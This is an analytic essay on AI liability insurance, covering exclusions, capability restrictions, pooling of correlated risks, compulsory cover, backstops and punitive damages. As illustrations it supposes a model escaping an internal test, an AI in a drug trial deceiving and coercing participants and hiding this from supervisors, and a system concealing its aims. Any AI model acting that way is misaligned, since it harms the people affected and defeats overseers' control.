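Critics of exclusions describe insurers that actively reduce risk. The research group LawAI argues that insurers try to reduce risk so that they can offer cheaper premiums and pay fewer claims, as car insurers do when they train drivers and track how they drive. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by OECD.AI, points to cyber insurers that ask about safeguards and charge less for good ones. These arguments apply to an insurer that knows it is covering AI and can check what its customers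 do. An insurer that excludes AI loses the chance to reduce risk in these ways, and that is a real drawback, but the silent cover it removes, under policies that did not mention AI, did little to reduce risk.

A company with only $400,000 could not pay the full damages with or without backups, so losing silent cover, meaning cover under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI, barely changes its behaviour. The exclusion mostly hurts its client, who could have collected $2 million from an insurer and can now collect at most $400,000.

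Insurers already provide little cover for the largest developers and the largest disasters, so they have little to withdraw. How carefully such a developer behaves may depend more on who controls it than on insurance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. The company also plans to give its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits. A company run this way might spend money to prevent harm that it would never have to pay for, but we cannot predict from insurance theory whether it will.

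Riedenstein expects insurers' retreat to lead to clearer safety standards, and sees signs of this in the advice industry figures are giving companies. Vish Nandlall recommends auditable records and human control over important decisions, while Cat Valverde recommends a live inventory of AI systems and independent tests for bias. This advice shows what companies might do, but not whether any did it because they lost cover. Human control and testing are also mainly forms of loss prevention, for which the theory's prediction is weaker.

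Researchers may soon be able to run a better test by comparing companies that have just lost cover with similar ones that are about to lose it. Companies renew their policies at different times of the year, so each insurer's exclusions will reach its customers in stages, much as the Texas guarantee rule reached oil producers. The researchers would need to count backups separately from approval steps, and to include companies that stopped using AI.

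## Whether insurance rewards restricting dangerous capabilities

Backups and approval steps leave a company free to sell the same service as before. A capability restriction costs the developer sales, or part of its lead over rivals, and most of the people it protects are strangers. Insurance might still make it worthwhile. In the Cato Institute version of their paper, Ben-Shahar and Logue expect liability premiums to price some unsafe drivers off the road. To reach the same conclusion about a dangerous AI ability, one needs five premises:

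1. The developer is liable for the harm that the ability causes.
2. The policy covers that liability.
3. The premium, or the offer of cover, depends on the ability.
4. Restricting the ability is the cheapest way to satisfy the insurer.
5. The saving exceeds the revenue that the developer loses.

All five must hold for the same harm, and three cases show how much they can vary. In the first, a paying customer uses a model to attack a power grid. In the second, a model escapes from a developer's internal test and damages other companies' systems. In the third, a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model in an attack.

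| Premise | Misuse by a customer | Accident inside the developer | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is liable | Uncertain | Likely | Doubtful |
| The policy covers it | Rarely, for the worst harms | Partly | Rarely, for the worst harms |
| Terms depend on the ability | Possible | Difficult | Easy before release, too late afterwards |
| Restriction is the cheapest response | Sometimes | Seldom | Usually |
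| The saving exceeds the lost revenue | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes |

### The gap between liability and harm

Liability is clearest for an accident at the developer itself. The developer built the system, ran the test and kept the logs, and no customer or criminal helped cause the damage. Victims would know whom to sue, though some might fail to recover purely financial losses.

When a customer uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can blame the customer, and investigators may never learn which model the customer used. A developer that published the model's weights can also argue that someone else altered the product.

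Some harms would produce no claim. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance but gives several examples of harms it would miss. Victims of AI-written misinformation or election interference are unlikely to have a case. A developer would also owe nothing if it published details of its training methods, lagging rivals caught up, and the leaders then took less care to stay ahead. Publishing model weights could have the same effect, and no single victim could trace a loss to it.

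Weil warns that strict liability in one country may push AI development into others, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. Liability would also do little to restrain a government that used a dangerous capability itself, because governments can often shield themselves from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages.

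Penalties set by statute can be small compared with the harm. California's 2025 transparency law, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe it, limits penalties to $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

Insurance may itself narrow the gap a little. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, predicts that people harmed by a small firm's AI product will sue the developer of the underlying model if the small firm cannot pay and the developer is visibly insured. Trout adds that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, though the memo describes the evidence on juries as mixed. Successful claims of this kind would raise the premium for a dangerous capability, which would increase the reward for restricting it. Weak claims would not have this effect, because a developer may face them whether or not its model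 is dangerous.

### Exclusions for the worst harms

According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If hackers working for a foreign government used a model to shut down a power grid, the exclusions for warlike acts and infrastructure failure could both apply. Trout also expects insurers to exclude chemical and biological weapons from compulsory AI cover if the law allows it.

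An insurer has no reason to offer a discount for restricting a dangerous capability if its policy excludes the harm that capability could cause. If the policy excludes pathogens, for example, the insurer saves nothing when a developer makes its model worse at virology. It has more reason to reward the developer for reducing coding errors that lead to claims it does pay. A developer that followed its insurer's priorities could therefore make its product more reliable but leave it just as useful for making weapons.

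Per-claim limits have a similar effect, because the insurer gains nothing from a restriction that shrinks a loss but leaves it above the limit. Trout notes that a $5 million per-claim limit applies to a whole data breach, even if the victims file 50 lawsuits.

A developer bears any loss its insurance excludes, which may give it a reason to prevent that loss. Before 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the new date, insurers excluded the resulting losses and pressed customers to fix the fault. Trout cites this episode, which shows that insurers can draw attention to a danger by refusing to cover it. But restricting a model, unlike fixing the date fault, makes the product less useful to some buyers.

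### What the premium can depend on

Insurers find it hard to measure how well a developer's safeguards work, but they can much more easily find out whether it has published a model's weights, lets anonymous customers use the model, or offers it to the public at all. This is an advantage of basing premiums on access to capabilities rather than on the developer's care. An insurer could charge more for open access than for access limited to known customers, even with only a rough idea of either risk.

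Insurers may not use it, however. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to base premiums on revenue and industry instead, as cyber insurers did. A restriction would then lower the premium only by lowering revenue. If a developer with annual sales of $81 billion gave up $100 million of them, a $160 million premium proportional to revenue would fall by about $200,000.

A liability policy typically lasts a year, but people can keep and copy published model weights indefinitely. A higher premium can discourage a developer from publishing weights only if the developer expects it beforehand, because the model cannot be withdrawn afterwards. A developer that expected to pay an extra $20 million a year for ten years might reconsider publishing, but one that expected to drop its cover after the first year would count only $20 million in extra premiums.

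For accidents inside a developer, the insurer would again depend on the developer to disclose its unreleased models and tests.

### Cheaper ways to satisfy an insurer

A developer that wants a lower premium will look for the cheapest change its insurer will accept. To prevent misuse, it could check customers' identities or block certain requests, and still sell the capability to everyone else. To prevent a model from escaping during a test, it could disconnect the test machines from the internet, which costs far less than not training the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer options because it can't monitor the people who run the model or cut off their access, so the obvious precaution is not to publish the weights.

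Trout notes that liability insurers can cut their losses either by reducing harm or by helping policyholders avoid liability. Suppose that a developer has $2 billion of cover and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that uses all of it. The insurer's expected payout is $20 million a year. A restriction that halves the chance of disaster would cost the developer $50 million in profit and save the insurer $10 million. Lawyers who could defeat two claims in five would cost only $2 million and save the insurer $8 million, but they would not make the disaster any less likely.

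Hiring the lawyers also makes the restriction less valuable to the insurer. Once the lawyers have reduced the expected payout to $12 million, halving the chance of disaster saves the insurer $6 million instead of $10 million. Legal defence and capability restriction are therefore substitutes for the insurer, although only the restriction protects people outside the contract.

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance could follow the pattern of cyber insurance, where the lawyers that insurers supplied protected information from later lawsuits but did not improve security. They imagine AI insurers requiring "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court. The *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* memo similarly predicts that developers will favour controls that are easy to display, and warns that a developer may keep its discount for a control that no longer works against newer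 failures.

The liability rule affects how much insurance rewards restricting dangerous capabilities. Under negligence, courts in practice compare a defendant with the rest of its industry. Trout argues that insurers will then help every customer reach the usual standard but have less interest in raising it. A monopoly insurer might oppose a better standard, because customers that hadn't adopted it would then fall short. If leading developers all sold a dangerous capability, an insurer could defend each of them by pointing to the others. Strict liability removes that defence, though lawyers could still dispute what caused the harm.

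### The saving and the lost revenue

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a leading developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. If a developer could nevertheless buy a $2 billion policy at 8 percent, it would pay $160 million a year, and a 25 percent discount for restricting a dangerous capability would save it $40 million a year.

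Anthropic's sales in October 2026 were running at about $81 billion a year, so it was taking in the equivalent of the $40 million discount in a little over four hours. If an ability brought in 0.1 percent of those sales and half of that was profit, restricting it would cost slightly more than the discount. Even free insurance would save only 0.2 percent of revenue. The discount would matter more to a developer with sales of $1 billion, because it would equal 4 percent of revenue, but such a developer might not be able to afford the policy.

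A 25 percent discount could be too large or too small, depending on how the insurer sets the loading, which is the part of the premium above expected claims. If the chance of a full payout is 1 percent, expected claims are $20 million and the other $140 million of the premium is loading. A restriction that halves the chance reduces expected claims by $10 million. If the loading shrinks in proportion, the premium falls by $80 million, or 50 percent. If the loading is a fixed charge for the capital the insurer must set aside, the premium falls by only $10 million, or about 6 percent.

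A developer that can pay its debts also has its own money at stake. Suppose the restriction cuts the yearly chance of $20 billion of harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a reduction worth $100 million a year to society. The table shows how much profit a risk-neutral developer would give up each year to make the restriction, depending on how much of the harm it would be liable for.

| Arrangement | Developer owes all $20 billion | Developer owes $5 billion |
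|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $25 million |
| $2 billion policy, flat premium | $90 million | $15 million |
| $2 billion policy, $40 million discount | $130 million | $55 million |

The discount raises the incentive of the developer that owes $5 billion from $25 million to $55 million, which is still little over half of what the restriction is worth to society. Insurance therefore changes this developer's decision only if the restriction costs between those two amounts. If it costs $70 million, the developer will not adopt it even with insurance, although society would gain. Making the developer liable for all of the harm would lead it to adopt the restriction without insurance.

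If the law made insurance compulsory, an insurer's refusal to provide it could have a much larger effect than the discount. Suppose a new model would add 10% to a developer's annual sales of $81 billion. Each month of delay in releasing it would cost the developer $675 million in revenue, about 17 times the yearly discount. The *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* memo predicts that some firms will scale back projects they can't insure or can't afford to insure.

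An insurer's refusal to cover a model encourages the developer to restrict the model's dangerous capabilities only if the insurer would cover the restricted version. If no insurer will cover the developer whatever it does, it cannot operate, and restricting the model would not change that. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory". The developer must also be unable to get cover from a less strict insurer, including a captive insurer that it owns.

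The insurer, too, might hesitate to refuse the policy in the example, because it would give up a premium of $160 million to avoid expected claims of $20 million. An insurer with only four or five customers would be reluctant to turn one away unless it feared that a single payout would ruin it.

A modest discount is most likely to work when it rewards a developer for not publishing its model's weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access to the model, so holding back may cost it little revenue and could even earn it some. It would lose whatever it hoped to gain from outsiders building on its model for free. But a developer is also least likely to be liable for harm done with published weights, and an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to offer the discount.

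### Insurance and the demand for capable models

Insurance could also make developers less willing to restrict dangerous capabilities. CSIS presents insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption, and wider adoption increases the revenue developers could lose by restricting their models. If affordable cover led 10,000 more companies to pay $200,000 a year each for AI models, developers would take in another $2 billion a year. That is 50 times the $40 million discount, though several developers would share the revenue.

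Few of those companies would be paying for help with weapons, but useful and dangerous abilities overlap. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht notes that a good AI laboratory assistant might help someone make a biological weapon and that an automated software engineer might commit cybercrime. A developer that weakened its model's ability to find software flaws would lose customers who wanted to fix them. Adoption therefore raises the cost of restricting abilities that businesses use every day, but has little effect on the cost of blocking detailed help with pathogens, which hardly any business needs.

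A government that subsidised insurance to encourage adoption could directly weaken the reward for prevention. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) compares two kinds of subsidy. One takes a fixed amount off the price of each dollar of cover, which does not change the reward for prevention. The other pays a fixed share of the premium, so the government receives the same share of any discount. If the government paid a quarter of the developer's premium, the $40 million discount would save the developer only $30 million.

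Lakdawalla and Zanjani also question Ehrlich and Becker's finding that insurance and loss prevention can be complements, which they trace to an unusual assumption about the loading. Under more common assumptions, they find that lowering the price of insurance from a fair level leaves prevention unchanged or reduces it. If they are right, Ehrlich and Becker's finding gives even less reason to hope that cheaper insurance will lead developers to restrict dangerous capabilities.

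Insured developers may also take more risks. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* suggests that they might release models sooner, give them more autonomy, and advertise their insurance as proof of safety. After an incident, they might put off withdrawing a model because the insurer shares the cost of delay. The memo gives reasons for these effects but no measurements. In the table above, a $2 billion policy with a flat premium lowers the value of the restriction by only $10 million, so moral hazard should be fairly weak at a developer that could lose many billions of its own.

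### Where the misuse goes next

If a developer restricts a dangerous capability and the people it turns away find another model, the restriction can remove that developer's liability but leave most of the harm in place. Lakdawalla and Zanjani model a similar problem in which terrorists divide their resources among several similar targets, and each target's owner can pay for protection such as guards or fences. If the terrorists can see that one target has become better protected, they shift resources from it to the others. With five targets and a fixed total, each of the other four receives a quarter of the amount moved away from the protected one.

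Protection also makes terrorism less rewarding overall, so terrorists may shift some of their resources from attacks to propaganda or other nonviolent activities. In the model, this deterrence never fully offsets the diversion of attacks to unprotected targets, which end up in more danger than before.

Suppose that misuse of one developer's model causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and the developer's insurer pays for it. The developer then removes the capability being misused. The people responsible for 60 percent of the harm switch to an equally capable model from a rival developer, which is also insured. Those responsible for another 20 percent switch to a weaker open model and do half as much damage, and the rest give up.

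| Who benefits from the restriction | Fall in yearly claims or harm |
|---|---|
| The developer's own insurer | $100 million |
| An insurer that covers both developers | $40 million |
| Society | $30 million |

If each developer has a different insurer, the insurer of a developer that restricts a dangerous capability may offer a discount worth more than three times the good the restriction does. An insurer that covered both developers would set a more accurate discount, since it would also pay the rival's extra claims. This is an argument for insuring the leading developers together. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that a mutual would enforce standards, have its members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Dattani co-founded the insurance business AIUC and so has a commercial interest. A mutual of leading developers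 would still not account for harm done with open models from non-members.

A new AI capability may exist in only one or two models, so people who are refused access have fewer alternatives than terrorists, who can always find another building. While no rival matches the developer's model, the people it turns away must use something less capable, and the restriction prevents most of the harm. This benefit shrinks as rivals catch up, so an insurer that set a discount for the restriction when the capability was new would need to revise it within months.

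Competition to be less attractive to criminals could even raise standards. Lakdawalla and Zanjani consider terrorists who attack only the most vulnerable target. Each target then wants slightly more protection than the least protected of the others, which leads to an arms race. Developers whose premiums depended on misuse might likewise try to be slightly stricter than their most permissive rival. Much of this spending is wasted when the targets are buildings, but with AI models it could make dangerous help harder to find, until criminals turned to models with published weights, whose restrictions nobody can tighten.

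If protection is hidden, terrorists can't avoid the well-protected targets, and Lakdawalla and Zanjani find that protecting one target can then make all of them safer. Their example is Lojack, a concealed transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves did not know which cars had one, so it protected other people's cars as well. Ben-Shahar and Logue report in the Cato Institute article that insurers often gave a 20 percent discount for installing it.

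The nearest equivalent for AI is monitoring that quietly identifies a criminal and alerts the police. A criminal who is refused knows to try another model, but hidden monitoring might make every model that runs on a developer's own servers seem risky. Criminals could still use open models. In the terrorism model, hidden protection also fails to deter a group so committed to violence that it would not switch to anything else.

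Rules that apply to every developer reduce displacement more directly. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A developer that delays alone may lose customers to rivals that keep building the same abilities. Mandatory checks would slow the rivals too, at least in the countries that adopted them.

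### Insurance and public limits on capabilities

Insurers have sometimes helped bring about public safety rules. American car insurers funded crash research and lobbied for mandatory airbags, as Ben-Shahar and Logue recount in the Cato Institute article. When the federal road safety agency withdrew a rule requiring new cars to have passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything, the insurer State Farm opposed the manufacturers in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. v. State Farm Mut* (1983). The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, according to ELR's summary (1983). Trout cites airbags as evidence that insurers can try out safety measures that governments later require.

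The comparison with AI depends on whom the insurer covers. State Farm insured drivers, so a rule that made manufacturers pay for better protection saved it money on claims. An AI developer's liability insurer would be asking the government to restrict its own customer's product. Cyber insurers are more like State Farm. They pay when hackers break into a policyholder's systems, whichever AI model the hackers used, so they would gain from a limit that bound every developer, without having to prove which one was to blame. For many of the harms that escape liability, some insurer would therefore still have a reason to support public limits.

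Insurers could also lobby for weaker liability. Trout thinks this worry is easy to exaggerate, because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had much influence. But that study covered broad changes in state law, so it is weaker evidence about a new industry in which a few wealthy developers and their insurers would both want weaker liability.

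Leicht objects that private governance may weaken the state. He was writing about SB-813, a California bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over misuse of their models if they met the standards of a licensed private body. In 2025, a committee held the bill back. Leicht argues that officials who leave oversight to private bodies lose the expertise they would need in an emergency, and that such bodies cannot stop a reckless release. He compares these bodies to the credit rating agencies whose mistakes came under scrutiny only after the 2008 financial crisis. He also doubts that lawsuits frighten developers who believe their next model will transform the world and make them vastly richer.

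Insurance differs from SB-813 because an insured developer remains liable and must pay whatever its policy does not cover. But the doubt about motives applies at least as strongly to a discount of $40 million a year. An insurer can refuse cover before a release, but this stops the release only where the law requires cover. In that case, the power to stop the release comes from the government, even if an insurer makes the decision.

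Whether officials lose expertise depends on what insurers have to share. Schwarcz and Wolff would begin with public reporting of risks and incidents, which would inform both governments and insurers. Trout accepts that private regulation can crowd out public regulation, but notes that the two can also support each other, for instance when private and public regulators combine their incident data. If an insurer kept its test results confidential, officials would know no more than before and might assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

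Even a well-informed insurer puts a price on risk rather than banning an ability, as a regulator can. A policyholder that finds a precaution too expensive can pay a higher premium instead, so the AI developer that earned most from a dangerous ability could keep it. That is sensible if the premium reflects all of the harm. But if the policy covers only $2 billion of a disaster that could cost $200 billion, the developer can keep the ability while other people bear most of the risk, and a government restriction would protect them better.

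## Losses too large for insurers, and proposals for compulsory cover

Developers cannot simply buy larger policies, because insurance depends on pooling many losses that happen at different times. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million when an AI agent fails, and the failures are independent. Their insurer would pay $100 million in an average year, and between $70 million and $130 million in nearly every year. If it collects $100 million a year in premiums and holds $30 million in reserve, it can almost always pay every claim.

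Now suppose that all 10,000 companies rent the same model, and that a single flaw has a 1 percent chance each year of making every agent fail at once. The expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, so it needs a reserve of almost $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve costs about $500 million a year. Each company then pays about $60,000, made up of the fair premium of $10,000 and about $50,000 for the reserve. When the failures are independent, the reserve adds only $150.

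Even a weak link between losses makes pooling much less effective. For n similar policyholders, the standard deviation of total claims, which measures how much they vary, is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

where σ is the standard deviation for one policyholder and ρ is the correlation between any two. With 10,000 policyholders, a correlation of just 0.01 makes total claims vary ten times as much as independent losses would. Finding more customers hardly helps. Quadrupling their number halves the variation relative to premiums if losses are independent, but leaves it almost unchanged at a correlation of 0.01.

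An insurer of the leading developers would also have very few customers. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing $20 billion of harm. Premiums equal to the expected harm would total $1 billion a year, so a new insurer would need 20 years to collect enough for one disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the first ten years would be about 40 percent. Developers copy each other's methods and could share a flaw, which would make two disasters in quick succession more likely.

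Trout lists the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable: many similar and independent policyholders; accidental losses; a clear time, place, cause and amount for each loss; a calculable chance of loss; and an affordable premium. AI catastrophes fail the tests of independence and calculable odds, and may fail the test of a clear cause if nobody can tell which model an attacker used. Trout adds that insurability is partly subjective because it depends on how much risk insurers are willing to take.

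### The most that insurers will cover

The largest single policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, and Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover in total.

American insurers in this part of the market have about $1.1 trillion of capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims. A $20 billion payout would use less than 2 percent of it, but the same capital also supports policies on homes, cars and factories. Trout estimates from total premiums that insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion under those policies, or roughly 30 to 40 times their capital. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all the capital even if it led to no other claims.

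Some of the money could come from outside the insurance industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that cover for AI catastrophes may require catastrophe bonds, a mutual of developers, special liability rules and government backstops. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if the disaster happens. Trout cites a 2020 report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, turned to these bonds for earthquake cover. AI catastrophes lack the long record that investors can use to estimate the odds of an earthquake.

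Trout also compares how insurers have handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that they cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure, and have done very badly with dangers they had not considered. This is one reason Trout wants a law to name the AI catastrophes that insurers must cover.

### Two ways to make cover compulsory

Trout compares a mandate that would do little about catastrophes with one designed to prevent them.

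| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | The few most advanced developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or widespread failures of AI agents |
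| Captives | Permitted | Barred |
| Likely insurers | Competing specialists, and captives for the largest firms | One mutual or joint insurer |

#### The broad mandate

Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for this business. Uncertainty would push their prices up, but they would also want market share and claims data, which would push prices down. If the law let financially weak insurers take part, some might charge too little. Most insurers would wait to see what claims arrived instead of studying the technology, and would exclude catastrophes wherever they could.

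The largest developers would satisfy the law through captives, which are insurers they own. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so it creates no moral hazard, and a developer that can pay for the harm it causes has as much reason to take care as before. Trout objects that a captive doesn't correct the developer's other problems, such as competitive pressure and overconfidence. Nobody outside the company examines its risks or can refuse to cover them.

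Trout concludes that the broad mandate would do little, if anything, to improve welfare. This seems right for catastrophes but too pessimistic for ordinary failures at small firms. Compulsory cover would ensure that their victims were paid, and risk-based premiums might make such failures less common, as they seem to have done with leaks from fuel tanks in Michigan.

#### The narrow mandate

A law requiring a developer to carry $2 billion of catastrophe cover would also have to get a new insurer set up, because that is several times what insurers seem willing to sell a developer. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the government makes existing insurers cover a risk together.

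A mutual would return any surplus to its members, so Trout expects its premiums to be lower. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as happens in the nuclear industry. Only insurers with a strong financial rating could provide the compulsory cover, which should help the mutual resist pressure from its members to charge too little. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist add that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work in AI insurance and could benefit from a mandate.

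Suppose five developers form a mutual that gives each of them $2 billion of cover and splits every loss equally among them. If one developer's model causes a $2 billion loss, that developer pays $400 million and its four rivals together pay $1.6 billion. This weakens the developer's reason to be careful but gives its rivals a strong reason to watch it. The mutual would need inspections, conditions on cover or risk-based premiums to turn the rivals' concern into better precautions.

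The rival developers in a mutual might not supervise one another well. Established developers could agree on rules that suited them all or kept new competitors out. A mutual also leaves the risk inside the AI industry. If a disaster led investors to abandon every AI company, the mutual's members might be short of money just when it asked them to pay. A joint underwriting association would be safer in this respect, because its capital comes from insurers that also earn money from insuring houses and cars. Trout nevertheless ranks it second, expecting it to charge more and do less to prevent losses.

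Some critics doubt that insurers can price AI risks. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because nearly all the relevant experts work for AI companies. This is a fair point against relying on an agency, but it does not show that an insurer would succeed.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance out of concern that private auditors would be lenient with the developers that chose them. It points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles. Insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for crashes. They also see enough crashes to find out when a rating is wrong, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes might wait decades for its first claim.

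The narrow mandate would still leave most of the largest losses uncovered, and the premium would encourage precaution only against the part of a loss that the policy covers.

### Government backstops

A backstop is a government promise to pay for losses above what private insurers cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes one as the top tier of a three-tier system. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and federally backed reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) would cover the most extreme events. The federal tier addresses the shortage of private capital. The need for the industry pool is less clear, because private insurers are best at covering losses of that kind.

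The effect of a backstop on safety depends on what developers pay for it. In the earlier example, a precaution that halves a 1 percent yearly chance of $20 billion of harm is worth $100 million a year to an uninsured developer that could pay for all of the harm. In a variant of that example, a private insurer covers the first $2 billion at a fair, risk-based premium, and the government covers the other $18 billion.

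| What the government charges | Value of the precaution to the developer | Yearly cost of all cover without the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $20 million |
| A flat fee of $180 million | $10 million | $200 million |
| A fair, risk-based fee | $100 million | $200 million |

A free backstop removes nine-tenths of the developer's incentive to take the precaution and encourages it to release models that are not worth the risk. A flat fee solves the problem of unwise releases but does not restore the incentive to take the precaution. Trout expects national compensation funds with flat charges to create the worst moral hazard, and cites America's oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

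Moral hazard can arise even if a government refuses to set up a backstop. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry or help disaster victims. If developers expect a rescue anyway, the first row of the table already describes their situation, and an official scheme with a well-set fee would make them more careful. If they do not expect one, a scheme with a badly set fee could make them less careful.

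Trout later suggested that the government could cap what developers owe, which would lower premiums. A high cap should create little moral hazard, on the theory that developers and insurers would do little more to prevent a $100 billion loss than a $50 billion one. Weil rejects caps for AI. He argues that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, either themselves or through private insurers, because nobody knows how to make an AI system safe however capable it becomes, whereas engineers do know how to make nuclear reactors safe.

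### Charging developers for surveyed risk

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government cover the AI disasters that private insurers cannot. Any developer training a model above a certain level of "effective compute" would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the developer's methods use it. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

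To get honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening next year, and predicts how many others will choose each answer. The survey then rewards answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. An answer's score is

log (actual share ÷ average predicted share),

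where the average is geometric. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose that 60 percent of experts would see warning signs in their work if the danger is real, and 20 percent if it is not, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the outset. An expert who has seen warning signs concludes that the danger is probably real and predicts that 50 percent of experts will answer yes, while an expert who has seen none predicts that 33 percent will.

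If the danger is real and everyone is honest, 60 percent answer yes. The average prediction is only about 43 percent, so a yes earns a positive score. The table shows the expected score for each kind of expert if all the others are honest.

| | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen warning signs | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Has seen none | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth. But an expert who expects many others to lie may do better by lying too, so Trout wants most respondents to be independent experts with no stake in the fees.

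A developer has a stake in the survey's result. If 100 people answer, and the fee for a training run is their average estimate of the yearly chance of harm multiplied by $20 billion of harm, a developer that answers zero instead of 1 percent lowers its fee by $2 million. The reward for honesty would have to exceed that amount. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee, but the answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, giving it a reason to exaggerate the danger. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from polling experts just before the survey.

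A larger difficulty is that honest experts can be wrong. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and the scoring rewards answers that are surprisingly common, whether or not they are right about the danger. Trout acknowledges the method needs more testing.

The fee may also fail to reward precautions. Trout complains that the government's old fees for covering nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running a plant more carefully. Fees based on effective compute could have the same flaw if the survey's questions distinguished models only by size. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for equally large training runs, and both would save money mainly by training smaller models. The survey would need questions about each developer's precautions for the fee to reflect them.

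Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a formula that favours projects with several backers. The government would top up the contributions to each project until the total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula gives developers a reason to share research that would help everyone, though they could abuse it by funding each other's projects.

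No government could compensate anyone after human extinction, so the fee for that risk would in effect be a tax. It could still make developers more careful, because they would pay it before training the model.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Victims also cannot collect full damages if a disaster bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it.

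In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each suffer a $100,000 loss, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

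This approach makes developers pay only if dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents first. Suppose a system carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. The table shows what its developer expects to pay if a court would award $2 billion after a near miss. It also shows how large the award would have to be for the developer's expected payment to equal the full $2 billion.

| Chance of a near miss | Expected payment with a $2 billion award | Award needed |
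|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion |

The method works badly when near misses are rare, as Weil recognises, because the necessary award then becomes larger than the developer could pay, which is the problem he set out to solve. He also accepts that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes. For instance, a developer might train its model not to deceive patients without removing the underlying cause of the deception. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but a system clever enough to hide its aims until it could do great damage would cause both.

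The law is another obstacle, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. In the drug trial, the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil argues that state courts could relax these rules and that legislation could do so sooner. Trout objects in a 2024 paper that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

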